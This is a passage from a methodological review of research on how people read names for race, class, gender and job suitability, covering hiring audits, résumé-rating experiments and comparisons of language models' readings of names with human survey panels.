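Abel and Burger asked respondents how many out of ten people with a given name were Black, white, Hispanic and so on, and paid a bonus for accuracy. This measures how sure each respondent is, unlike most surveys, which ask only for the race someone associates with a name. About 90 percent of respondents thought white was the most likely race for both Colin and Robert, but on average they gave Colin a 77 percent chance of being white and Robert 60 percent. Abel and Burger calculated that the usual one-answer question would have missed about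 half of the racial penalty.

Names that people read as Black did worse on most of the questions. Compared with a name that a respondent was certain was white, one they were certain was Black was

- 29 points less likely to strike them as responsible
- 27 points less likely to strike them as trustworthy
- 25 points less likely to strike them as cooperative
- 34 points more likely to strike them as assertive.

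The employers expected Black workers to have 0.7 fewer years of education but to be equally motivated. They also expected them to transcribe about 25 percent fewer receipts correctly. The real difference was below 9 percent in the earlier study's data on 2,400 workers, so these employers were not simply applying accurate averages, which the standard theory of statistical discrimination assumes employers do.

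The employers then made ten hiring choices, each between two names, and earned 10 cents whenever they picked the worker who had been more productive. They were 29.6 percentage points less likely to hire a worker they were sure was Black than one they were sure was white. The table shows how much this gap shrank when Abel and Burger adjusted for the employers' other beliefs about the two workers.

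| Beliefs adjusted for | Racial gap in hiring |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6 points |
| Education | 24.6 points |
| Productivity | 21.3 points |
| Seven character traits | 20.3 points |
| All of these, and age | 13.1 points |

More than half of the gap was therefore associated with beliefs about education, age, ability and character. The remaining 13.1 points may not be purely an effect of race, because nobody asked the employers about family background or income.

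The class associations of particular names don't easily explain one of Abel and Burger's results. Respondents split about evenly over whether Jackson was a Black or a white name. Among people who read the same name differently, those who thought it more likely to be Black expected about 15 percent lower productivity. This comparison removes any associations that everyone has with Jackson, but not those that differ from person to person; for example, someone who pictures a Black Jackson may also picture a poorer one.

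The impressions also affected choices that involved money. Each respondent picked one of the six workers as a partner in a trust game, in which the partner receives some money and decides how much to return. People who had called a name trustworthy were almost 80 percent more likely to pick its owner. In the hiring task, a randomly chosen third of employers had only two seconds per decision. The racial gap in their choices was about 25 percent larger, which is worrying given how quickly recruiters skim applications.

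A 30-point gap is far larger than those audits find, and the experiment's design probably explains much of the difference. These employers saw only a first name, had been asked minutes earlier what race it suggested, and stood to lose 10 cents. A recruiter with a résumé can read the applicant's education rather than guess it from the name.

The seven traits are a small part of what a name can suggest. Elder and Hayes found enough variation in their ratings of 26 characteristics that two audits could both use well-recognized Black women's names and still suggest quite different women to employers. They advise researchers to pick names that signal race with as few other differences as possible. Finding two names that match on one or two traits should be easy with 336 to choose from, but matching them on all 26 is probably impossible.

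### Gender and skin color

Names can also signal less than researchers assume. Goh's *Are Brenda, Juanita, and Latoya More Feminine Than Jia and Neha?* reports three studies in which 1,100 Americans rated Chinese and Indian women's names as less feminine than Black, Hispanic and white women's names, and Chinese and Indian men's names as less masculine than the other men's names. Earlier research with photographs of Asian women's faces had found something different.

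In the third study, participants were less sure whether the Chinese and Indian names belonged to men or women. Someone who can't tell whether Jia is a woman has little reason to call the name feminine, so the ratings may reflect unfamiliarity with the names more than any belief about Asian women. In an audit, if every employer takes Emily to be a woman but some are unsure about Jia, a difference in callbacks between the two names could come from gender as well as ethnicity.

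A name can even affect how people judge a face. In *Colored Perceptions*, Garcia and Abascal (2016) showed 560 Americans ten photographs of faces that people in an earlier test had been about equally likely to call white or Hispanic. They randomly paired each face with a Hispanic or non-Hispanic name, often close equivalents such as Juan and John or Margarita and Margaret. Participants matched the skin in each photograph to a chart of 11 tones directly below it.

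The same faces received darker ratings under Hispanic names, averaging 3.71 compared with 3.45. The shift was larger for men's faces (0.37 of a tone) than for women's (0.16). Garcia and Abascal describe the overall difference as about a quarter of people choosing one tone darker, but a smaller group making bigger changes would produce the same average difference.

Garcia and Abascal could not say which association caused the effect. They had tested 64 names, hoping to find Hispanic names that did not suggest a lower class, but every distinctively Hispanic name suggested a lower class than the non-Hispanic names did. They kept the most recognizable names and accepted that race, class and immigrant status might all contribute.

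### Is class separate from perceived race?

Some researchers see the class signal as a flaw in the instrument and would remove it by finding Black and white names that suggest the same class, so that the second term of the model disappears. Crabtree and colleagues describe both this position and the opposite one, that the class signal is "a feature, not a bug" because assumptions about class are one way racial discrimination works.

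Matching names on class is difficult because most white names suggest a higher class than most Black ones. A researcher has to pick either one of the few white names that suggest a lower class or a Black name that suggests a higher one. Such Black names tend to be ones that educated mothers choose, and Gaddis found that people less often recognize these names as Black. Using them therefore weakens the racial signal, which shrinks the gap that an audit measures.

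The remedy also assumes that perceived race does not affect perceived class. But an employer might read the name DaShawn, infer that the applicant is Black, and conclude from this that he probably grew up poor. The employer would not have assumed this about a white applicant with the same record. In this case, adjusting for perceived class would remove part of the effect of perceived race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone as Black already includes perceiving a cluster of associated traits, such as where the person probably lives, so race can't be isolated from those traits. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had rejected the usual model of discrimination for the same reason. That model imagines changing a person's race while everything else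 stays the same, which she considers impossible because race is partly made up of social meanings. The political scientists Sen and Wasow also describe race as a bundle of attributes, but think researchers can usefully study them one at a time.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides wrongly assume that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. He defines two effects, both of which a randomized experiment can measure. Let Y(*r*, *c*) be the callback rate for applicants whom employers take to be of race *r* and class *c*. For a comparison of white and Black applicants,

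all-else-equal effect = Σ [Y(white, *c*) − Y(Black, *c*)] × *w*(*c*)

within-race effect = Σ Y(white, *c*) × *w*_white(*c*) − Σ Y(Black, *c*) × *w*_Black(*c*)

where each sum runs over the classes. The first formula uses one set of class shares, *w*, for both races. The second uses each race's own shares. The invented example from the start of this section shows the difference, with these callback rates:

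| | Taken for middle class | Taken for working class |
|---|---|---|
| Taken for white | 12% | 8% |
| Taken for Black | 10% | 6% |

Within each class the gap is 2 points, so the all-else-equal effect is 2 points. For the within-race effect, 20 percent of the white applicants and 60 percent of the Black applicants count as working class. The white rate is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2 percent and the Black rate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 percent, which gives the 3.6-point gap that the audit recorded.

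Whether an analysis holds candidates' other attributes equal can change its conclusion. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favor Hispanic candidates. He found a preference when he let the other attributes vary with ethnicity in a way he specified, but none when he held them equal.

Leavitt thinks that researchers should decide which attributes to hold fixed according to their question. A study of police force, for example, might compare civilians who are equally likely to carry a weapon, because a weapon can justify force, but let dress and neighborhood differ by race, because those can't. The same reasoning suggests that hiring audits are right to equalize work experience and qualifications, which are fair grounds for choosing between applicants. A guess that someone's parents were poor is not a fair ground, so an audit of how much a name like Lakisha hurts an applicant's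 chances has no reason to remove the effect of that guess. Someone deciding how to reduce the gap would still want to separate the effect of assumed poverty from the effect of race, since employers might need to correct a belief about poverty in one case and a dislike of Black applicants in the other.

Researchers have less control over this choice when they use names than when they write out a candidate's attributes, because each reader decides what else a name implies. One employer may take Jamal for Black and poor, another may take him for Black and middle class, and a third may not think about his race at all. To know which effect an audit has measured, researchers need to ask the same people about both race and class. Separate averages for race and class can't show whether the people who took Jamal for Black were also the ones who took him for poor.

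## Experiments on names and judged fit for an occupation

In a résumé-rating experiment, participants read a résumé under a randomly chosen name and rate how well the applicant would suit a job. Because participants know they are in a study, researchers can also ask them what race they assumed, what they think of that group, and why they gave the rating. The employers in a correspondence audit don't know they are being studied, so researchers can't ask them whether they assumed an applicant named Jamal was Black, poor or both.

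Participants' answers are less trustworthy when they know they are in a study. They won't have to work with the person they choose, and those who suspect that the study is about discrimination may hide a preference. Derous, Ryan and Serlie (2015), in *Double Jeopardy Upon Resumé Screening*, told Dutch recruiters that the study would help develop a tool for training and assessing recruiters. They mixed the résumés with other tasks, such as a test on the ethics of recruitment, and asked about prejudice only afterward.

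### Strong and weak résumés under four kinds of name

An *occupational stereotype* is a belief that members of a group suit or do not suit a type of job. King, Madera, Hebl, Knight and Mendoza (2006) tested whether such beliefs explain why people rate the same résumé differently when the name on it changes. White managers evaluated strong and weak résumés with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white names.

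According to a later summary by Bavishi, Madera and Hebl in *The Effect of Professor Ethnicity and Gender on Student Evaluations*, the managers rated applicants with Asian names highly and thought them suited to high-status jobs, whether the résumé was strong or weak. A strong résumé helped applicants with white and Hispanic names, but applicants with Black names got poor ratings even with strong credentials. This fits Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that a better résumé brought Black applicants few extra callbacks.

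King and colleagues also found that occupational stereotypes varied with the differences between names. One explanation is that a manager infers an applicant's group from the name, thinks of the jobs that people in that group usually hold, and rates the applicant accordingly. A manager who already pictures an engineer may overlook a weak résumé. But the causation could also run the other way, if a manager dislikes an applicant for some other reason and then calls him unsuited to high-status work.

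Bavishi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 375 students at two private high schools in Houston. Each student imagined working as a research assistant for a professor, then read that professor's CV under a name such as Tyrone Jackson, Yuan Zhang or Brett O'Connor. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Professor | Competence | Deserves the post | Interpersonal skills |
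|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.46 | 5.23 | 4.80 |
| Asian | 5.66 | 5.44 | 4.81 |
| White | 5.61 | 5.57 | 5.08 |

The students thought Asian professors were as competent as white ones but worse with people. If employers think the same way, an Asian name could help an applicant for a technical job and hurt an applicant for a sales job. But the differences are small and don't come from names alone, because the CVs also listed memberships such as the National Association of African-American Professors.

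### A thesis that found no effect of the name

Carthen's (2014) master's thesis, *Ethnic Names, Resumes, and Occupational stereotypes*, repeated the design with a different set of names (white, Asian Indian, Nigerian, Muslim and "non-traditional" Black). Each of 170 people who said they had hiring experience read a strong or weak résumé, evaluated the applicant overall and judged their suitability for several occupations. Participants gave strong résumés better evaluations, but the name made no significant difference, and a strong résumé did not help some groups more than others.

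Carthen's sample was too small to support the conclusion that people who make hiring decisions do not evaluate applicants differently because of their names alone. About 34 people read each of the five kinds of name. A comparison of two groups that size will usually detect a difference only if it is around 0.7 standard deviations or more, a large effect in this field. In Bavishi's study, the gap between students' judgments of whether Black and white professors deserved the post was about 0.3 standard deviations. Carthen's experiment would detect a gap that size only about one time in four.

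The choice of names could also explain the conflict with King's results. Many Americans have firm stereotypes about which jobs Asian Americans do, but probably fewer have them about Nigerians. Someone who can't tell which group a name comes from also can't apply an occupational stereotype to it.

An overall evaluation can also hide a stereotype. If readers think an applicant with a certain name would make a better cashier but a worse lawyer than other applicants, they might still give them all the same overall rating. Carthen did not test occupational stereotypes as an explanation because the names had produced no overall difference to explain. Comparing the names separately for each occupation would have tested the theory better.

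Finally, participants may have avoided giving answers that looked racist. King's managers may have done the same, although they still rated Black applicants lower. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against the 2006 results, but a larger series of experiments has since contradicted part of those results.

### One job title, several advertisements

Pope's 2023 dissertation, *How Racial and Ethnic Stereotypes Lead to Context Dependent Patterns of Hiring*, reports experiments that varied both the name and the job. The experiments, which Pope and colleagues published in 2026, build on research suggesting that Americans stereotype Asian Americans as high-status but foreign, and Black Americans as lower-status but more American.

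In the first experiment, 500 White undergraduates acted as hiring managers filling a post called "Program Response Specialist". The unfamiliar title kept them from relying on what they knew about who usually does the job. Some read an advertisement for someone "dedicated to democracy and happiness for all Americans", some read one for a highly educated, high-status person, and the rest read a neutral one. Each student chose between two applicants, one with a Black name and one with an Asian name.

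| Advertisement | Chose the Black applicant | Chose the Asian applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically American | 76% | 24% |
| Neutral | 52% | 48% |
| Stereotypically high-status | 62% | 38% |

The American advertisement produced a gap of 52 points, which statistical analysis linked to how familiar the students expected each applicant to be with American culture. An experiment with only the neutral advertisement would have suggested that the names didn't matter.

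The result for the high-status job contradicts King and colleagues' finding that managers favored Asian names for such work. Pope suggests that the students were reluctant to express negative views of Black applicants. To reduce the effect of this reluctance, participants in the next experiments were asked to predict what American hiring managers in general would do. In one, 304 MBA students, most of whom had been responsible for hiring, judged five men's names this way. They expected managers to prefer Asian and white applicants to Black, Latino and Arab ones for the high-status job.

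This restored the pattern King had found, but it doesn't establish that the undergraduates were hiding their views, because the MBA students saw names without résumés and answered a different question. People can believe that other managers discriminate without wanting to discriminate themselves, so these ratings may partly measure how much people know about discrimination.

For the American job, the MBA students expected managers to prefer white applicants, then Black ones, then Asian, Latino and Arab ones. Another 303 undergraduates gave similar answers about women's names, except that they expected managers to treat Arab and white women equally well for the high-status job.

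Pope also tested whether an English first name would help Asian applicants. In an online experiment, 1,039 White adults chose one of three men for the American job, with names such as Tyrone Jefferson, Martin Gonzalez and Tony Wang. They chose the Black applicant 57 percent of the time, the Latino applicant 23 percent and the Asian applicant 21 percent. Among people who chose either the Black or the Asian applicant, about 27 percent chose the Asian one, close to the 24 percent in the first experiment, where the Asian names were foreign. The English first name therefore seems to have helped little, although nobody compared the two kinds of name in a single experiment.

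The 57 percent figure makes the preference look stronger than it was. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the Black applicants' hireability at 5.54 and the other two groups' at 5.27. When people can choose only one applicant, a small difference in ratings can decide most of the choices. Real employers also have to choose one applicant when they have one vacancy, but not when they call back everyone who seems good enough.

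Participants had no white applicant to choose, so the result doesn't mean that they favored Black applicants in general. The advertisement may also have affected the result for reasons that have little to do with culture. The American job in the first experiment required United States citizenship, and Pope describes the online experiment as using the same advertisement, so some participants may have been guessing who was a citizen. The MBA students' advertisements did not have that requirement, and the Asian and Latino names still did worse.

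Pope's research also included 330 real employment discrimination cases. Court cases can show that people lose jobs because an employer thinks they are foreign, but not how often this happens, because few applicants learn why they were rejected and even fewer sue.

### An Asian woman who applies for a technical job

A name can also affect which of several stereotypes a reader applies. Aneeta Rattan of London Business School and her colleagues studied this using a fictional Asian woman applying for a job as a computer technician. According to Pacific Standard's *When Stereotypes Collide*, 43 male undergraduates each interviewed one of two research assistants who played the applicant and gave prepared answers.

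One version of the application called her Gloria and showed her sex in a large box. Another called her Chia-Jung Gloria Tsay, showed her race in a large box and mentioned that she spoke Chinese. The men rated her highest when the application emphasized that she was Asian and lowest when it emphasized that she was a woman. They recommended paying her $2,267 a year more in the first case than in the second.

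The interviewers met the applicant, so they presumably all knew she was Asian and a woman. The form changed only which of the two stood out. Two larger online experiments gave similar results, but in one the emphasis made no difference for a job teaching English literature.

Pacific Standard concluded that such a woman's last name is an asset and her first name a liability. The experiment can't show this, because the boxes and the mention of Chinese changed along with the name. The salary figure is also very uncertain, because only about 14 men saw each version.

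### Jobs that employers associate with men or women

The effect of an applicant's origin on real employers also depends on the job. Di Stasio and Larsen (2020), in *The Racialized and Gendered Workplace*, analyzed a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 19,000 applications, one per vacancy, in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The jobs ranged from hairdressing, where 88 percent of workers are women, to skilled trades, where 3 percent are.

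In some jobs with mostly female staff, employers favored women over men mainly among applicants from the ethnic majority. For payroll clerk jobs, 28 percent of majority women and 16 percent of majority men got a positive reply, compared with 17 percent of minority women and 13 percent of minority men. Employers seem to have treated being a woman as a qualification mainly for white applicants.

The study's regression estimates how far each group falls behind majority applicants of the same sex, depending on the share of women in the occupation. The table applies these estimates to an occupation where 15 percent of workers are women, such as software development, and one where 75 percent are, such as payroll work.

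| Applicants | Shortfall where 15% are women | Shortfall where 75% are women |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 21 points | 7 points |
| Black women | 11 points | 11 points |
| Middle Eastern, North African and Pakistani men | 18 points | 6 points |
| Middle Eastern, North African and Pakistani women | 15 points | 12 points |
| Asian men | 6 points | 5 points |
| Asian women | 7 points | 8 points |

Di Stasio and Larsen suggest that employers stereotype Black and Middle Eastern men as masculine and find them threatening in jobs they already associate with men. They did not ask employers about stereotypes, so this is a guess that fits the replies. The same theory also predicts that if employers saw Black women as masculine, Black women would do relatively well in male-dominated work, but they found no clear sign of that.

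The estimates also assume that the penalty changes steadily with the share of women, which doesn't match every job. Among men who applied to be software developers, 51 percent of minority applicants and 56 percent of majority applicants got a positive reply. In the skilled trades, the figures were 44 and 60 percent. Both fields are overwhelmingly male, so the sex of the workforce can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps employers were too short of developers to be choosy.

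The study is better evidence about origin than about names, because applicants also mentioned their background in the cover letter, listed their languages and, in Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, attached a photograph.

### Jobs that leave more to the employer's judgment

An American audit found a different reason why the racial gap in callbacks varies between jobs. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management jobs and 1.7 points below in office and administrative support.

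Braun and colleagues argue that employers discriminate more when they have to judge something vague, such as leadership, than when they can check a certificate or a test score. To test this, they randomly gave some applicants an extra credential, either an internship in sales and client work or a combination of programming and data analysis skills. In jobs with more checkable requirements, these credentials closed the gap between white men and all other applicants, narrowing it by about 4 points. They did not narrow the gap in jobs that relied more on judgment.

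This could help explain why a strong résumé helped Black applicants so little in King's study, since high-status jobs tend to leave the most to judgment. However, the jobs were not randomly assigned as the credentials were, so some other difference between the two kinds of job could be responsible.

### Recruiters, client contact and prejudice

Derous and colleagues varied how much client contact the job involved and measured the recruiters' attitudes. In their first experiment, 60 recruiters rated four equivalent résumés, from a Dutch woman, a Dutch man, an Arab woman and an Arab man, for a clerical job with little or frequent client contact. In the second, 124 recruiters did the same for a consultancy job with little, moderate or frequent contact, and also rated applicants with a mixture of Dutch and Arab cues. The résumés signalled origin through both names and memberships, such as membership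 of an Arab association. The table gives the average suitability ratings, from 1 to 5.

| Job and client contact | Dutch woman | Arab woman | Dutch man | Arab man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, little | 3.35 | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.05 |
| Clerical, frequent | 3.53 | 3.08 | 3.34 | 2.78 |
| Consultancy, little | 3.87 | 3.90 | 3.97 | 3.80 |
| Consultancy, moderate | 4.06 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 3.97 |
| Consultancy, frequent | 3.62 | 3.36 | 3.96 | 3.16 |

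For clerical jobs, recruiters rated Arab applicants below Dutch ones and Arab men lowest of all, and the amount of client contact made no significant difference. It did for consultancy jobs, where recruiters rated Arab men nearly as high as Dutch men when the job involved little contact but 0.8 points lower when it involved a lot. Arab women were only about a quarter of a point behind Dutch women in the high-contact consultancy job. Derous and colleagues think recruiters saw Arab women as helpful and so as a better match for work with clients.

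For the moderate-contact job, recruiters rated the Dutch man almost a point below everyone else in the table. No stereotype about Arabs accounts for this, and it may be specific to these 44 recruiters.

Recruiters who expressed more prejudice against Arabs on a questionnaire gave Arab applicants lower ratings. The correlation was clear for clerical jobs (−0.44 for Arab women and −0.35 for Arab men) but weak for consultancy jobs (−0.09 and −0.14). A test of automatic associations, which times how quickly people pair Arab names with unpleasant words, did not predict the ratings in either experiment.

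For consultancy jobs, prejudiced recruiters marked Arab applicants down when the job involved little or a lot of client contact, but not when it involved a moderate amount. Every résumé listed one job that involved clients and one that did not, so the applicants best fitted jobs with moderate contact. Derous and colleagues suggest that prejudiced recruiters discriminated when an imperfect fit gave them an excuse.

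The paper is less clear about social pressure. The text reports that recruiters who tried to appear unprejudiced because of other people's expectations rated Arab applicants higher, but the correlation table shows the opposite for Arab men (−0.25).

American evidence also suggests that the judge's opinions affect the choice. In a simulated hiring task described in Fortune (2023), White participants who opposed affirmative action were more than twice as likely to choose an applicant with a White-sounding name as one they perceived as Black, whether or not they had to hurry.

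### What an occupational perception is

An *occupational perception* is a judgment of how well the bearer of a name would suit a particular job, made by a particular group of people. For a name *n*, a job *j* and a population of judges *G*, all of whom see the same résumé,

S(*n*, *j*, *G*) = average suitability rating that judges in *G* give to an applicant named *n* for job *j*.

The résumé has to stay the same across names because its content can change the effect of the name, as it did for the managers in King's study. As with perceived race, the average rating doesn't show how much raters disagree, so researchers should also report the spread of the ratings.

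Averaging ratings across jobs can hide large effects. Derous's recruiters rated Arab men 0.17 points below Dutch men for one consultancy job, 0.90 above them for another and 0.80 below them for a third. Averaged over the three jobs, the ratings were almost equal, at 3.65 for Arab men and 3.64 for Dutch men.

Judged fit also depends on who is judging, as perceived race does. The claim "People think Achmed is unsuited to consultancy" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies which people and which consultancy job.

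## Comparing language models' readings of names with people's

Testing whether a language model can predict what people assume about a name requires people's answers for comparison. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* measures accuracy against the race that voters reported for themselves, so its figures don't show how well models predict other people's assumptions. A few small studies have asked people and models about the same names. There is more evidence on models that imitate survey respondents in general. These simulated respondents tend to disagree with each other less than real people do, which matters for names because a perception distribution records how much people disagree.

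### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers have to give people and the model the same names in the same form, with the same question and answer choices. Gaddis's respondents read a white first name very differently once a Hispanic surname followed it, so a model's answer about Emily Hernandez can't be checked against people's answers about Emily. Researchers also have to say which people the model should match. A model could agree closely with American adults but poorly with Belgian adults, who mostly can't tell which country a foreign name comes from.

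The comparison also has to cover the whole distribution of perceptions, because the most common answer doesn't show how many people gave it. Suppose 95 percent of a panel read one name as Black and 65 percent read another that way, which is close to what Gaddis found for DaShawn and Bria with Black surnames. The table compares three invented models with this panel.

| | Share reading the first name as Black | Share reading the second name as Black | Average miss | Difference between the names |
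|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 65% | | 30 points |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 15 points | 0 points |
| Model C | 85% | 60% | 7.5 points | 25 points |

All three models give the majority label for both names, so they would all get perfect scores on a test that checked only that label. Model A always answers "Black", so it misses by 5 points on the first name and 35 on the second, and its answers don't reflect the difference between them. Model B has a smaller average miss but is no better at telling the names apart, so a researcher should check both the average miss and how well a model separates the names.

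The lost difference would matter to someone using a model to choose names for a correspondence audit. If 92.4 percent of people read the audit's white names as white, the earlier formula for misreading implies that the audit would record about 87 percent of the true gap in callbacks with the first name and 57 percent with the second. Model A predicts 92 percent for both names, so a researcher who trusted it could pick the second and wrongly take the smaller recorded gap as a sign of fair treatment.

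Two distributions can also agree on the share of "Black" answers and differ everywhere else. If *P* stands for people's shares, as before, and *Q*(*r* | *n*) is the share of a model's answers that name group *r*, a simple measure of the distance between them is

D(*n*) = ½ × Σ |P(*r* | *n*, *G*) − Q(*r* | *n*)|

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Say that 65 percent of people answer "Black", 30 percent "white" and 5 percent "none", while a model's answers are 65 percent "Black", 5 percent "white" and 30 percent "Hispanic". The model has the Black share exactly right, but the distance is 30 points.

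A model should not have to match one panel of people more closely than a second panel would. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* is a convenient benchmark because it gives an average and a variance for each of 600 full names, from surveys in 2021. Its rate for Lakisha Jackson, 89.1 percent, has a standard error of 4.6 points. Two panels of that size would typically differ by about 5 points on her name through chance alone, and by more on a name that divides people. But the tables are public, so a model may have learned them in training and could match them from memory. A stricter test would ask the model about names nobody has surveyed yet, then ask people about the same names.

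Each person on a panel gives one answer, and the shares come from people disagreeing. It is less obvious how to get shares from a model. A researcher can ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The researcher can also have the model answer in the role of many different people, or ask it outright what percentage of people would say "Black".

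A drawback of counting repeated answers is that their spread depends on the temperature setting. *AgentFairBench* sent the same hiring prompts to an openly downloadable model twice at each of six temperatures. The model returned the same score both times in 98 percent of cases at a temperature of 0, but in only 27 percent at a temperature of 1. A researcher could tune the temperature until a model's spread matched people's on some names, but would then have to check that the match held on other names.

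### Names in word embeddings

The best-known early result on names in language technology comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), published in *Science* in 2017. The paper used word embeddings to compare names with other words, not with survey answers. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

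Their test gives each name *w* a score:

s(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to pleasant words − average similarity of *w* to unpleasant words

Caliskan and colleagues modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Their test instead measures how similar names are to pleasant words such as "love" and "friend" and to unpleasant ones such as "evil" and "murder". Each word is represented by a list of numbers, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. European American names such as Adam, Nancy and Katie were closer to the pleasant words than names such as Jamel, Latisha and Malika, according to the summary in *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), which says the training text contained 840 billion words. The test reproduced a range of biases already known from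 the Implicit Association Test.

This was good evidence that ordinary web text carries associations like those people show under time pressure, but it doesn't establish how people read any particular name. The researchers sorted the names into racial groups beforehand, so the test doesn't measure which race a name suggests. Each name also has a single position, so the test can't capture disagreement between readers.

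The scores can also reflect how often Black names appear in a text rather than attitudes. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, ran the test on 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Areas whose tweets scored as more anti-Black also had higher average bias on the Implicit Association Test, with a correlation of 0.23, and the relationship held after adjustment for poverty, education and population. But the correlation fell to 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers allowed for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets.

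Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words. Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black people live, so they end up near unpleasant words regardless of what residents think of Black people. The study used tweets and a different embedding program, so it doesn't overturn the 2017 result, but it does mean that the distance between a name and an unpleasant word may partly measure how rarely people write the name.

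*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) put the same names into short sentences such as "This is Katie" and ran the test on later programs that represent whole sentences. Evidence of human-like bias varied from program to program.

How often people write a name could still matter in current models, because these models process text in pieces called tokens. Some first names have their own token and others are split into fragments, a divide that doesn't exist for people. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) pairs 200 whole names with 200 fragmented ones, matched on frequency, length and strength of racial association, to separate the effect of the splitting from the effect of the name.

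### Thirty names, ten people and four models

*AgentFairBench* directly compares how people and language models read 30 names, which were written for a test of discrimination by AI systems. The list has five men's and five women's names for each of three groups, and includes Jamal Washington, Lakisha Washington, Greg Walsh, Emily Walsh and Jose Rodriguez. Ten volunteers and four models saw each name alone, with no résumé. Two of the models were commercial ones from a single company. The others, a Llama model and a Qwen model, were open-weight, so anyone can download them.

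| Reading | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Intended race | 100% | 100% for all four |
| Black-coded names read as lower status | 56% | from 0% (Qwen) to 93% |
| White-coded names read as lower status | 0% | 0% for all four |
| Hispanic-coded names read as foreign-born | 95% | 70% (Llama), 100% (Qwen) |

The models and the people agreed completely on race, but we can't learn much from this because the names were too easy. Many of them come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's distinctive names. Models A, B and C from the invented example would all have scored 100 percent on names like these if the test counted only the majority answer. Names that divide people, such as Bria or Jasmine, would show whether a model can tell a strong signal of race from a weak one.

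The volunteers' perfect score is surprising. In the surveys of 600 names, the most recognizable Black name had a recognition rate of 89.1 percent. If each reader had a 90 percent chance of reading each Black-coded name as intended, and mistakes were independent, ten people would get all ten names right about once in 38,000 tries. Some of the difference comes from online respondents rushing through the surveys. The volunteers were also recruited by the study's team and may have been unusually attentive or familiar with such names.

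The models differ much more on social status. One described Black-coded names as lower status 93 percent of the time, and Qwen never did. The researchers conclude that the models' readings were in the right direction but too strong. That conclusion fits the first model but not Qwen, which missed the association.

The choice of model would make a large difference in an audit that tries to separate class from race. In the earlier invented example, applicants whom employers took for working class had a callback rate 4 points lower. If we treat "lower status" as "working class", class would account for 2.2 points of the gap between Black and white names based on the volunteers' readings, 3.7 points based on the strongest model's, and none based on Qwen's.

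The human figure is also imprecise. Ten people rated ten Black-coded names, which gives 100 answers, but one person's answers are not independent. Someone who thinks of all such names as poor gives the same answer ten times. If every volunteer had been that consistent, the uncertainty range around 56 percent would be about 25 to 87 percent. The figures for both Qwen and the strongest model fall outside even that range.

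The volunteers read 95 percent of the Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born. In Landgrave and Weller's larger survey, respondents took names such as Joe Garcia for an immigrant's 41 percent of the time, and changing Joe to Jose added only 12 points. The questions and the names differed, so the gap need not mean that either group was careless. Qwen's rate of 100 percent is close to the volunteers' but far above the survey's, so a claim that a model matches people has to say who those people were.

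The researchers also had people and models rate how familiar each name was, on a scale of 1 to 5. People rated Black-coded names 3.01 on average and the other two groups 3.95. The commercial models rated Black-coded names lower than people did, at 2.37 and 2.87, and the open-weight models rated every group near the middle.

### Eighty names in the Netherlands

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, November 2026), a Dutch study, used more people, names and models. It examined attitudes to Straattaal, a youth variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. The main experiment paired words with names such as Ayoub and Dennis, so the researchers first needed to know what people associated with those names.

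Sixty-five native Dutch speakers each rated 28 names from a pool of 80, which gave about 23 ratings per name. Half the names in the pool were common among Dutch-born people whose parents or grandparents had come from abroad, and the rest came from lists of popular names for each decade since 1960. Participants placed each name on a seven-point scale from "certainly migration background" to "certainly Dutch background" and judged the bearer's gender, age and social class.

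People's readings matched the intended background for every name except Adam and Sara, which more of them took for native Dutch names. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between raters was .80 for gender and .79 for ethnic background, but .40 for age and .27 for class. The average class rating for a name therefore describes few individual raters, and a model that reproduced it would be a poor guide to how any one Dutch reader sees the name.

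Oldenhof and colleagues then asked language models the same questions about the same 80 names, in eight answer formats. The 13 models in their initial pool included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and smaller models built for Dutch or for European languages. How closely the models' answers matched people's varied by model and question, and the match was generally closest for gender.

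One of the Dutch models, GEITje-7B-ultra, correlated with people's ethnicity ratings at −.71. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls. The model barely distinguished between the names, but the small differences it did produce ran in the wrong direction. The strong negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that it confidently classified Ayoub as a native Dutch name and Dennis as a migrant's.

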